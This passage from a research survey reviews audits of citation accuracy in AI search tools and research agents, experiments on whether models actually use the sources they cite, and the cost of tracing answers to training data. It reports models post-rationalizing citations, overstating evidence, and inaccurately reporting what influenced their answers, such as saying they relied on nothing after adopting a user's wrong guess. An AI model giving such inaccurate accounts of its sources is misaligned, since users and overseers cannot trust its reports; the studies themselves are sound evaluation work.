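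Language models can also overrate how well a source supports a claim. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) had people check 100 of a language model's verdicts. Only two were wrong, and both overstated the support for a claim.

A judge may also lack the text that an answer cited. Xu and colleagues couldn't read cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Forecasts on cited weather pages had also changed by the time the researchers downloaded the pages.

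The results also depend on how citations are matched to sentences. Onweller and colleagues assume that a citation at the end of a passage covers all the uncited sentences before it. Models often cite this way, but under this rule a page meant to support only the last sentence can be marked down for not supporting the earlier ones.

### Three audits of AI Overviews

Agnoli and colleagues sent Google 3,611 health questions over three days in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI compiled to test language models. One overview answered a parent's question about a child's bumped head with advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages contained.

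Another 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. If those count as unsupported, as they would in a measure of recall, about a third of the factual statements had a supporting citation, or 40% after the correction for HallOumi's strictness. Both shares exclude statements whose cited pages the researchers couldn't fully read. Overviews with no sources were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

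Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 overviews for trending searches from March and April 2026 and extracted 98,020 claims from them. The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims, and 42% of the overviews had support for every claim. Of all the claims, 7.0% were not mentioned on any cited page, 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page, and the cited pages conflicted with one another on 1.4%.

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an audit of Google's AI Overviews that Oumi, the company behind HallOumi, carried out for The New York Times. The audit used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with short answers. Of the 1,609 overviews that Oumi could assess in early 2026, 91% answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect real searches, according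 to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times report.

| Audit | Questions | Text checked for each claim | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, often long | The pages cited for that statement | 47%, or 57% after correction |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Every page cited anywhere in the overview | 89% |
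| Webb | Difficult factual questions | Only the fragments that Google's links pointed to | 67% |

Subject matter doesn't explain the gap between the first two audits, since Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of claims in their health overviews, though they had only 74 such overviews. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were harder and note that the two audits used different kinds of judge. The amount of text checked probably matters too, since a claim is more likely to be supported somewhere in eight pages than in one or two. The lower figures are closer to what readers would find if they clicked the link beside a claim, and the higher one to what they would find if they read every page on the list.

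### Support and accuracy

Answers that are better supported by their citations may not contain fewer errors. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's citations supported it and how it scored against criteria written by physicians. Overviews without sources scored about as well as those with them.

This is weaker evidence against citations than it seems, because about 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost were for omissions, and a citation can't support a missing statement. Amani and colleagues rated individual claims instead. In ChatGPT's answers, claims that matched the citation beside them scored 3.47 out of 5 for factual accuracy, while claims with no support in any search result scored 2.84. Although a language model gave these ratings, they suggest that checking for support can help readers find less accurate claims.

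### Chatbots and research agents

The most recent tests of research agents measure partial support. In October 2026, Singha Roy and colleagues compared the main conclusions of reports from seven systems with all the evidence in the pages the reports cited. They scored each conclusion out of 5, and a score of 3 or more meant it was materially stronger or broader than the evidence. Depending on the question set, 25–27% of conclusions from GPT Sol 5.6 scored 3 or more, compared with 45–54% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% from Gemini Deep Research. These figures may be somewhat high, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the scores of 3 or more.

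Part of the problem was that the models had not read the pages they cited. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of those pages and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the text or only the instructions was much less effective.

Amani and colleagues examined ordinary chats as well as their test prompts. Depending on the system, 30–46% of claims were supported by the citation right after them. Other citations in the same answer supported many of the rest. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, a further 14–53% of claims had support only in search results that the answer didn't cite. So the model may have had evidence for a claim even when the citation is missing or unhelpful, but the reader can't see the page that would have helped.

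In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models as research agents. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Links that work | Pages on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
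| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, the share of facts supported by the cited pages fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the drop to information overload, though longer research may also lead a model to make more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

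These two tests of research agents mostly used models that the researchers had connected to search tools themselves, and consumer products may behave differently. In *Sources of Truth*, gpt-5.4-mini cited pages from 31 websites when used through OpenAI's API, while ChatGPT cited pages from 641 in English alone.

### Earlier audits and what has changed

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, for which journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed news answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The broadcasters used 30 shared questions plus optional local ones, as Search Engine Journal reported. Sourcing was the most common problem, with serious faults in 31% of all responses and 72% of Gemini's. The other three assistants each had rates below 25%. These faults included missing and misleading attributions,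 so the figures aren't comparable with the share of unsupported claims in other audits.

Also in 2025, Wu and colleagues audited medical answers from seven models. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that they found 50–90% of responses lacked full support from their sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support.

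In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools on the more basic skill of identifying a news article and its publisher from an excerpt. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong.

Researchers often quote the precision and recall figures from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, a 2023 audit by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang. People judged answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision), and 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations (recall).

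Since then, invented links seem to have become less common. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, counted a link as invented if it didn't work and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no copy of the page. By this measure, 3–13% of links from ten models, mostly from 2025, were invented. Amani and colleagues later found 1–2% using similar categories. Developers can reduce the problem further by having links checked automatically. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for this, confirmed dead links fell below 1%.

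The audits since 2023 have used different questions, judges and definitions, so it is unclear whether cited pages now support claims more often. Two of the audits repeated an earlier test, with opposite results. In the BBC's own tests, the share of responses with significant problems of any kind fell from 51% to 37% during 2025, according to ASIS International. But in a comparison covering only 158 questions, the share of Google's AI Overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, even though more of the answers were correct.

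### Kinds of citation error

A reader can see when a claim has no citation. Most other errors are harder to notice without opening the page.

| Error | Example | What a reader can notice without opening the page |
|---|---|---|
| Dead or invented link | An address that leads nowhere and has no archived copy (Rao and colleagues) | Usually nothing |
| Wrong page | For the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, a Facebook post with photos of a visit (Miami Herald) | Sometimes the site's name or the page's title |
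| Real page that lacks the claim | Advice to keep a child awake after a bump on the head (Agnoli and colleagues) | Nothing |
| Partial support | A claim that a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem it only reduces (Singha Roy and colleagues) | At most, suspiciously absolute wording |
| Unreliable page quoted accurately | A ranking from a journalist's hoax blog post (Miami Herald) | Sometimes an unfamiliar or unsuitable site |

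Occasionally a title is enough to reveal an error. When Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, it returned an overview with the claim that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, just above a Daily Mail headline about it.

However, the tests by Onweller and colleagues suggest that a reader who judged citations by their titles would accept most of the bad ones. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% led to a page on the right topic, but more than half of its citations failed the factual check.

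Readers can find the first four errors in the table by opening the cited page and looking for the specific claim. They may also find that the page contradicts the claim. For example, Google displayed a statement that there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame beside a link to the Hall of Fame's website, which lists him as a member.

Reading the cited page may not expose the fifth error, because the page does support the claim. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship that ranked him first among tech journalists. A day later, Google ranked him first among hot-dog-eating tech journalists and cited the victory. An entailment model would have classified the claim as supported. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from the claim to the citation,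 the passage and the reliability of the source.

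## Whether the model used the source it cites

A reader who opens a cited page and finds the claim there has established that the citation is correct, but not that the model used the page. In December 2024 Wallat and colleagues proposed that a citation should also be faithful, which requires three things:

1. The model received the cited document along with the question.
2. The document supports the statement.
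3. The document had a causal effect on the statement.

A model that answers "Berlin" from memory and then cites a page that agrees meets the first two conditions but fails the third. Wallat and colleagues think a model that post-rationalizes in this way should cite its own memory or leave the citation out.

Only an experiment can show whether a model used the source it cites, and Wallat and colleagues suggest two. In the first, someone changes the relevant fact in the cited document, and a model that used the document should change its statement or get the fact from somewhere else. In the second, which they carried out, someone adds irrelevant material, and the citation should stay where it is.

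### Planting words in another passage

Their experiment used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The model received five Wikipedia passages with each question and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then added a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to a different passage and asked the question again. Because the phrase alone is not evidence for anything, they treated a citation to the altered passage as a sign of post-rationalization.

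The model cited the altered passage 57% of the time when it had earlier judged that passage relevant but not cited it, 55% when it had cited the passage for some other statement, and 12% when the passage was picked at random. The paper's headline claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness comes from the first group. That figure measures how often the model cited a passage after a phrase was planted in it, so it doesn't estimate how many citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful.

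Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test in September 2026 with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One question was who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage from an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt and still supported the claim.

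They also added a control that the original experiment lacked, which was to run the same prompt without the planted words:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

When the words are added to an uncited passage, the second term is zero by design. Removing them restores the original prompt, and the model repeats its original answer because it always chooses the most probable next word. The citation moved for 14.0% of sentences on Natural Questions (the dataset Wallat and colleagues used), 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three datasets draw on Wikipedia and the last on other web text.

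The control made a large difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. If any citation to the altered passage counts, 79% to 90% of these cases look like post-rationalization. But the researchers chose these passages because the model had cited them before they planted any words, so the table counts only citations attached to the sentence that supplied the planted words.

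| Where the words went | Command R+ (Wallat and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B, after the control (Khan and Bhuyan) |
|---|---|---|
| A retrieved passage the answer did not cite | 57% | 3–15% |
| A passage the answer cited for something else | 55% | 11–20% |
| A passage from elsewhere | 12% | 2–11% |

The studies used different models and different citation rules. In Wallat and colleagues' study, Command R+ could cite several documents for one phrase, so it could add the altered passage and keep the original. Khan and Bhuyan allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop the original to cite the altered passage. Wallat and colleagues also left out the 30–37% of new answers in which the phrase did not reappear.

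### Whether rewarding right answers helps

Developers now train many search agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its final answer matches a reference answer. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all trained from the same Qwen model, and found that none cited sources more faithfully than the original. Search-R1 and ReSearch were statistically indistinguishable from it on all four datasets. R-Search had a higher rate of unfaithful citations on all four, though the difference was clear only on RAGTruth (5.9% against 2.9%).

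This is unsurprising, since none of the rewards depended on which passage the model cited. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, enough to halve the rate on Natural Questions, so it may have missed a modest improvement. The agents also had to answer from five fixed passages in a format they were not trained on, and they might behave differently when they run their own searches.

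Rewarding a model for its citations can raise a score called faithfulness. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for right answers, for citing the right documents, and for reasoning that a second model judged consistent with those documents. Its faithfulness score rose from 58% to 84% on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. But the judge checked whether the cited text supported the reasoning and whether the steps were consistent with each other, so a model that reasoned from memory and cited documents that agreed could score as well.

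### What a moved citation proves

In the Heath Ledger example, the passage about Ledger was in the prompt both times, and so was the right answer. The model may have read the name there both times and then attached the wrong citation number to it. A changed citation shows that the choice of citation depends on surface words, but it doesn't show that the model ignored the original passage when it answered.

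A citation that doesn't change in the test also doesn't show that the model used the passage. A model answering entirely from memory could pass if it was good at matching its sentences to supporting passages. Khan and Bhuyan describe roughly one in seven citations on the Wikipedia questions as unfaithful, but it would be safer to say that four copied words could change that many citations.

Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable explanation for the moved citations. Their prompt told the model to use only the numbered passages, and the altered passage did contain the planted words of the claim. In the Ledger example, that passage was about the Joker and ended "Heath Ledger plays the", which a hurried person might also accept as support. They did not check by hand how many of the moved citations could be excused this way.

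van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism inside another open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied internal signals from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

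Swapping the model's signal for the word "Uganda" in the question between the two runs could create or remove the model's tendency to cite, even though the question was identical in both. The signal apparently recorded whether the same name had appeared in the document. The signal at the answer word, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences, although we would expect it to be if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from there.

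The researchers also found that strengthening the relevant components by 20% produced more than 90% of the missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answer was correct. They conclude that citing can run in parallel with answering. The study covers one model, and its main experiments used a single document, so they test whether the model cites at all rather than which document it picks. The result still fits the planting experiments, because in both the citation follows matching words or names and can change while the answer stays the same.

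### Removing a passage

Testing whether the answer depended on the cited passage requires altering or removing that passage. The simplest test is to delete it, ask the question again and see whether the answer changes.

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, is a more economical relative of this test. It keeps the original answer and measures how probable that answer becomes when parts of the text are missing:

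1. Split the retrieved text into sentences and make 32 versions of it, leaving out each sentence with a probability of one half.
2. For each version, compute the probability that the model would write the original answer.
3. Find the weights *w* that best predict those probabilities from which sentences were present.

The third step fits the formula

log[p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

where *p* is the probability of the answer, *b* is a constant, and each *v* is 1 if that sentence was present and 0 if not. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, since an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the text had 98 sentences, and two of them accounted for most of the effect. The weights are the influence scores.

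Because ContextCite does not generate a new answer, it can detect a drop in the original answer's probability that is too small to change any words. Checking whether the user would have seen a different answer still requires generating one.

Both versions of the test have trouble when two passages contain the same information. Suppose a model receives two pages, A and B, that each give the moon's diameter, and that its probability of answering 3,475 kilometers is as follows:

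| Pages in the prompt | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | 95% |
| A only | 95% |
| B only | 95% |
| Neither | 20% |

Deleting only A or only B changes nothing, although together they raised the probability by 75 percentage points. A test that removes one page at a time would therefore miss their effect. ContextCite does better because about a quarter of its random versions lack both pages, so it will give each page some of the credit. But with ten such pages, only one random version in 1,024 would lack them all, and a run of 32 would probably include no such version. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their formula to fail in such cases. They advise users to set aside a few versions and check whether the weights predict their results.

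If a model already knows a fact, it can still state it after the page containing it is removed. Removal tests therefore give that page a very low score, as with the pandas documentation page described earlier, whether or not the model read the fact from the page.

Removing sources can also miss an indirect dependence. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the age follows from the birth year. ContextCite scores the second sentence with the first already in place, so it may find no source for the age, even though the birth year came from a retrieved page.

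### Changing a fact in every passage

Editing all the retrieved passages at once avoids the problem of duplicates. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, usually a date, and replaced it throughout the passages with a false one. If the model then gave the false number, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had relied on memory. They discarded cases where the model gave neither.

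In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of answers that came from memory rose with model size, from 1.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 15.7%. In the four largest of the six models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still carried a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages. So the presence of a citation is almost no help in judging whether an answer came from the passages or from memory.

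The rates depend on how far the false date is from the true one. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the rate was 8.5% when the date was off by two to five years, 13.3% at 18 to 40 years and 17.6% at 120 to 200 years. Evidently, a model is more likely to follow a passage that is slightly wrong than one that is absurd. In about a quarter of cases, this model gave both the date in the passage and the date from memory, and flagged the source as apparently mistaken. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages.

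Small details of the editing also affect the results. The researchers at first changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a model could read "2016 Summer Olympics" above text that gave a different year. They counted answers that matched the old title as memory, and fixing this mistake roughly halved the rates of answers attributed to memory.

Editing the passages makes them conflict with the model's memory, so the test can show which one the model follows. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original dates without any passages, but it followed the edited passages in 191 of those cases. In ordinary retrieval, the page and the model's memory usually agree. When the model saw the unedited passages, the date could have come from either the passages or its memory, and the experiment can't show which. It also can't show which of several passages the model used, because all of them changed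 together.

Abbas and colleagues then looked for a quicker way to spot the answers that came from memory. They scored each method by how often it ranked an answer from memory above one from the passages, so guessing would get 50%. ContextCite, which they ran on one model, got 51%. Removing one passage at a time got between 54% and 67%, depending on the model. The best methods compared the model's predictions for the disputed date with and without the passages and averaged 79%. Even so, at most 45% of the answers flagged as coming from memory had actually come from memory.

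Software that checks whether the passages support the answer averaged 51%. Abbas and colleagues say this is because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it remembers. That explains ordinary use well, but it doesn't fit their own test, where the edited passages no longer contained the remembered date. A careful reader would have caught every one of those citations, and the software missed them because it failed to detect the conflicting dates. When the passage and the model's memory agree, no check of support, however careful, could show which one the answer came from.

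### Models that cite their training data

Another approach is to train models to name their own sources. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes an attempt to do this for knowledge from pretraining. The model learns to associate the knowledge in each document with an identifier for that document, and then to give the identifier when it uses that knowledge in an answer. An earlier model, Galactica, learned to cite scientific articles by training on text that contained references, and source-aware training extends the idea to every pretraining document.

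In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed this further with Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers and documents the model had not seen before. They compared two ways of teaching the model the identifiers. Passive indexing adds the identifier to the end of each document. Active indexing also trains the model on synthetic text that restates the document's facts in many forms and combinations, so that it can recall the source when a question uses different words. They found that combining citations from memory with citations to retrieved pages made the model less vulnerable to poor search results.

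When a model correctly cites a document from memory, without searching, a reader can look up the document and check the claim. But the model recalls the document's identifier the same way it recalls the fact, and it can get either wrong. Training also teaches the model to name a document that contains the fact, so a correct citation means that the document supports the claim, not necessarily that the model learned it there. If only one document contains the fact, the model almost certainly learned it from that document, but a widely repeated fact has no such single source.

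### Training a model to report what changed its answer

Researchers can find out which information in the prompt affected a model's answer and train the model to report it. *Did the Model Use That?* (October 2026) introduces CREDIT, a method for doing this. The model receives a question with extra information, such as a user's guess, a retrieved passage or a search result. It ends its answer with a line naming whatever it relied on, or "none".

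To find the correct closing line, the researchers ask the same question four more times without the extra information. They count the information as influential if the model adopted the suggested answer but gives it in at most one rerun. If the model did not adopt the answer, or gives it in at least three reruns, they count the information as not influential. They drop the remaining cases, where the model adopted the answer and gives it in exactly two reruns. They then replace the model's closing line with the correct one and train the model on the result.

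They score the lines by balanced accuracy, the average of how often the model credits influential information and how often it leaves out information that was not influential. A model that always or never gives credit scores 0.50. On 105 trivia questions with a user's guess attached, training raised the scores of four open models from between 0.49 and 0.80 to between 0.85 and 0.90. The table shows results for a harder set of 1,708 questions, about half of them based on common misconceptions.

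| Model | Credits a guess that was influential | Credits a guess that was not | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B with CREDIT | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

None of the eleven leading commercial models scored above 0.66. A more precise prompt telling open models to name only information that changed their answer helped little. Training Qwen3-8B to acknowledge the user's guess in its reasoning made it do so there, but users often don't see the reasoning, and the closing line remained no better than chance.

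A simple rule that credits the guess whenever the answer matches it would score about as well as CREDIT overall, because a model seldom gives the same wrong answer as the guess unless the guess influenced it. But when the answer and the guess match, the rule doesn't show the user whether the model would have reached that answer alone. On those cases in the harder set, CREDIT's balanced accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.75 for the three main models, compared with 0.52 to 0.61 before training.

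The test closest to ordinary citation used passages written to argue for a wrong answer to a science question. Before training, Qwen3-8B credited the passage in 98% of cases where the passage influenced its answer, but also in 65% of cases where it didn't. After training, those rates fell to 86–92% and 21–38%.

### Errors in both directions

With CREDIT, Qwen3-8B still made 339 errors in 2,121 responses, about one in six. In 197 of those errors, it failed to credit information that had influenced its answer. For example, when asked which character Patrick Duffy played in *Dallas*, it answered "Bobby Ewing" all four times without a user's suggestion. When a user guessed J.R. Ewing, it switched to that wrong answer but reported that it had relied on nothing.

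In the other 142, the model credited something that had not influenced its answer. For example, it answered that a game of Monopoly has 32 houses, which a user had suggested, and added that it would not have given this answer without the suggestion. But it had given the same answer in all four reruns. Both kinds of error were more common when the model's own answers varied from one run to the next.

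The model did worst with information in the system prompt, the developer's instructions that users normally don't see. When a note there stated an answer, the trained model nearly always followed it, but credited the note in only 2% of the cases where the note influenced the answer. A report of "none" is therefore least reliable when the user has no other way to find out what influenced the answer.

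The researchers warn that such reports can create unwarranted trust, because a user may take "none" as proof that the model answered from its own knowledge. They recommend that in high-stakes settings, people also rerun the model without each piece of information in turn. They don't claim that the model is examining its own processing. It may have learned which kinds of question and suggestion tend to coincide with an influenced answer, which would be enough to produce a fairly accurate report.

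### When readers need to know

One might argue that readers who check a citation need not worry about whether the model used it, because a page can be good evidence for an answer it did not shape. Abbas and colleagues take the stricter view that a page lacks "confirmatory power" if it agrees with a claim it did not produce.

The objection seems right for a simple fact such as the moon's diameter. The page's value as evidence comes from whoever measured the moon, and how the model came to cite the page doesn't affect it. The same is true of any claim the reader can check in full against a page they have reason to trust, provided they open it.

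A correct citation is less convincing when the evidence is mixed. Suppose a model's training inclines it to answer that a drug is safe, and it retrieves five studies and cites the one that agrees. The reader can confirm that the citation is correct, but a model that picks citations to fit its answer would have cited that study even if the other four had reported harm. The reader therefore needs to know whether the answer took account of all five. Wallat and colleagues similarly argue that legal and medical documents can be so complex that confirming a single sentence is not enough to judge whether an answer used them properly.

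What influenced an answer also matters when the user treats it as a second opinion. If a user suggests a diagnosis and the model agrees, the agreement is some evidence that the diagnosis is right if the model would have reached it anyway, but no evidence if the model is only repeating the suggestion. Opening a cited page would confirm what the page contains, but not whether the model was repeating the user's suggestion.

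Someone who opens ten links and finds them all correct may reasonably start to trust the citations they don't check. This trust is justified if the model takes its answers from the pages, since later answers will come from the same process. If the ten answers came from memory, they were probably about well-known facts, so they are poor evidence that the model will be right about a recent event or an obscure regulation it has to look up.

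The people who run a system also need to know whether it uses the sources it cites, because if it doesn't, its answers may not change when the sources do. Suppose a company changes its refund period from 30 days to 14 and updates the page its chatbot retrieves. A chatbot that uses the page will give the new period, but one that answers from memory may keep saying 30 days while linking to the page that contradicts it. Citation checks done before the update would have missed this problem, because the page still supported the answer.

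## What each method costs to run for every answer

EK-FAC stores very little but can take hours to answer a batch of questions. TrackStar answers faster because it first builds an index far larger than the training text. A comparison of methods therefore has to cover the one-time work of preparing an index, the storage it takes up, the computing for each question, and what the person running the method must have access to. The calculations in this section use a training set of 15 trillion tokens as an example of a large modern one.

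### Searching text

If a chatbot already searches the web before it answers, citations add almost nothing to the cost. The search results are already in the model's input, and each citation adds only a few tokens.

Search can also be fast over a collection the size of a training set. *InstructRetro* (2023) describes a search by meaning over 1.2 trillion tokens, cut into 19 billion chunks. It reports that a single query takes about 0.1 seconds, or 4 milliseconds per query in large batches, using less than a terabyte of memory. A developer can run the same kind of search on a model's own training text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model that comes with a way to retrieve training data similar to its output. Such a search finds text that resembles the answer, which may not be the text that influenced it.

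OLMoTrace, which looks for exact matches, runs on a rented server with 64 virtual processors, 256 GB of memory and no GPU (the type of chip that runs most language models). It stores its index files on 40 terabytes of solid-state disks. In a test by Liu and colleagues, finding the matches and fetching the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds for answers that averaged 458 tokens.

The program spends most of that time reading from disk. For each token in the answer, it searches 12 pieces of the index, with about 40 steps per piece and two disk reads per step. That makes about 960 reads per token, and the disks can handle 80,000 reads a second.

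The index is several times larger than the text, but still manageable. *Cascade* (Khan and Pandey, 2026) counts two bytes per token for the text and five for the token's place in the sorted list, or 7 terabytes per trillion tokens. At that rate, OLMoTrace's 4.6 trillion tokens need about 32 terabytes, and 15 trillion would need 105. If the number of pieces grew in proportion to the text, each answer would take about 15 seconds on the same disks, or still 4.5 seconds on disks three times as fast.

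The developers of infini-gram, the search engine behind OLMoTrace, took about two days to build an index of 1.4 trillion tokens on a server with 128 processor cores. Khan and Pandey's program uses a GPU and is 3 to 8 times faster. It indexed 238 billion tokens in 37 minutes, so it could index 15 trillion, in pieces, in about 39 hours. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed index that a server with little memory can search from disk.

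### Storing a gradient for every passage

TrackStar keeps 65,536 numbers for each of 365 million passages. At four bytes per number, the index takes up:

365,000,000 × 65,536 × 4 bytes ≈ 96 terabytes

Chang and colleagues give the size as 87TB, which is the same amount in binary units. The passages contain 160 billion tokens, which would fit in about a third of a terabyte at two bytes per token, so the index is about 300 times the size of the text.

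A training set of 15 trillion tokens is 94 times larger, so the same method would need about 9,000 terabytes. Nobody has built such an index, and this extrapolation assumes the same average passage length, about 440 tokens, and the same amount of detail for each passage. Storing each number in two bytes would halve the total. But a larger model might need more detail, since the 8-billion-parameter model's scores were still improving at 65,536 numbers, when Chang and colleagues reached memory limits.

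TrackStar also compares each question with every stored gradient, so it has to read the whole index. The disks in Khan and Pandey's server hold 3.84 terabytes each and read 6.7 gigabytes a second. Storing 9 petabytes would take more than 2,300 of these disks, and reading them all in parallel would still take nearly ten minutes. The software library from Quirke and colleagues can use an approximate search, which doesn't compare the question with every gradient but may miss some of the top passages.

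Before answering any questions, the developer has to compute all those gradients, which takes about as much computing as training on every passage once more. A common rule of thumb is that a model uses two arithmetic operations per parameter to generate a token and six to compute a gradient for one. By that rule, a gradient pass over 15 trillion tokens takes as much arithmetic as generating nearly 100 billion answers of 458 tokens. Building the index would therefore roughly double the arithmetic per answer if the developer used it for 100 billion answers. The cost per answer would probably rise by less, because chips work less efficiently when they generate text one token at a time.

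### Smaller records

LoRIF, which Li and colleagues released in January 2026, makes each record smaller. The gradient for one layer of a network is a table of numbers. In one setting for GPT-2, the largest tables are 192 by 768 after the first round of compression, or 147,456 numbers. LoRIF replaces each of these tables with a list of 192 numbers and a list of 768, for a total of 960. Multiplying each number in one list by each number in the other gives an approximation of the table.

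The approximation is rough. For GPT-2, it keeps about 30–38% of the table's content, measured by the sum of its squared entries. But Li and colleagues found that, for the same storage, rough copies of large tables gave better scores than more exact copies of small ones.

The second problem with large tables is that the curvature correction needs a number for every pair of entries. For the GPT-2 layer above, those numbers would take up more than 80 gigabytes. LoRIF reduces this to a few gigabytes by keeping only the few thousand directions in which the gradients vary most.

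The largest test used Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and its 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. The table compares two settings of LoRIF with LoGRA, an earlier method that stores the whole compressed gradient.

| Method | Indexing time on two GPUs | Storage | Time for 1,000 queries | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGRA | 180 hours | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 seconds | 0.18% |
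| LoRIF, smaller records | 186 hours | 334 GiB | 223 seconds | 0.26% |
| LoRIF, larger records | 200 hours | 1,335 GiB | 844 seconds | 0.39% |

The time in the last row works out to 0.84 seconds per query, but only when 1,000 queries run as a batch. Someone with a single question would still have to wait for the program to read all 1,335 GiB.

These results are for fine-tuning data, not pretraining data. Li and colleagues cut each example to 512 tokens, so the whole set has at most 1.9 billion tokens. A pretraining set of 15 trillion tokens is at least 7,700 times as large. If storage and indexing time grew in proportion, the larger records would take up about 11 petabytes and the smaller ones about 3, and indexing would take at least 3 million GPU-hours. LoRIF makes it much easier to trace answers to fine-tuning data, but an index of the pretraining data would still be enormous. Li and colleagues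 leave tests at that scale to future work.

### Recomputing gradients or retracing training

EK-FAC avoids the storage problem by recomputing the training gradients for each batch of queries. In Li and colleagues' test with GPT-2 and 233,000 passages, its curvature tables took up only 2.1 GiB, but scoring 487 queries took 20 hours. LoRIF took 3 seconds to 5 minutes, depending on the setting, but its scores were less accurate.

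Better software can reduce the time. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a library, released in September 2026, that was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. A layer's gradient is the product of two smaller sets of signals, and the library can either multiply them out or work with them separately. Both methods give the same answer, so the library estimates which is faster for each layer and operation.

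They also compared the methods' accuracy and speed on a single GPU. They trained three models on a small amount of extra text, then removed 50 passages one at a time and repeated the training after each removal. Each cell in the table gives the rank correlation between a method's scores and the effects of those removals, followed by the time the method took to score 64 queries.

| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo 3 (7 billion) |
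|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.83, 21 minutes | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| SOURCE | 0.77, 14 minutes | 0.28, 7.8 hours | Out of disk space |
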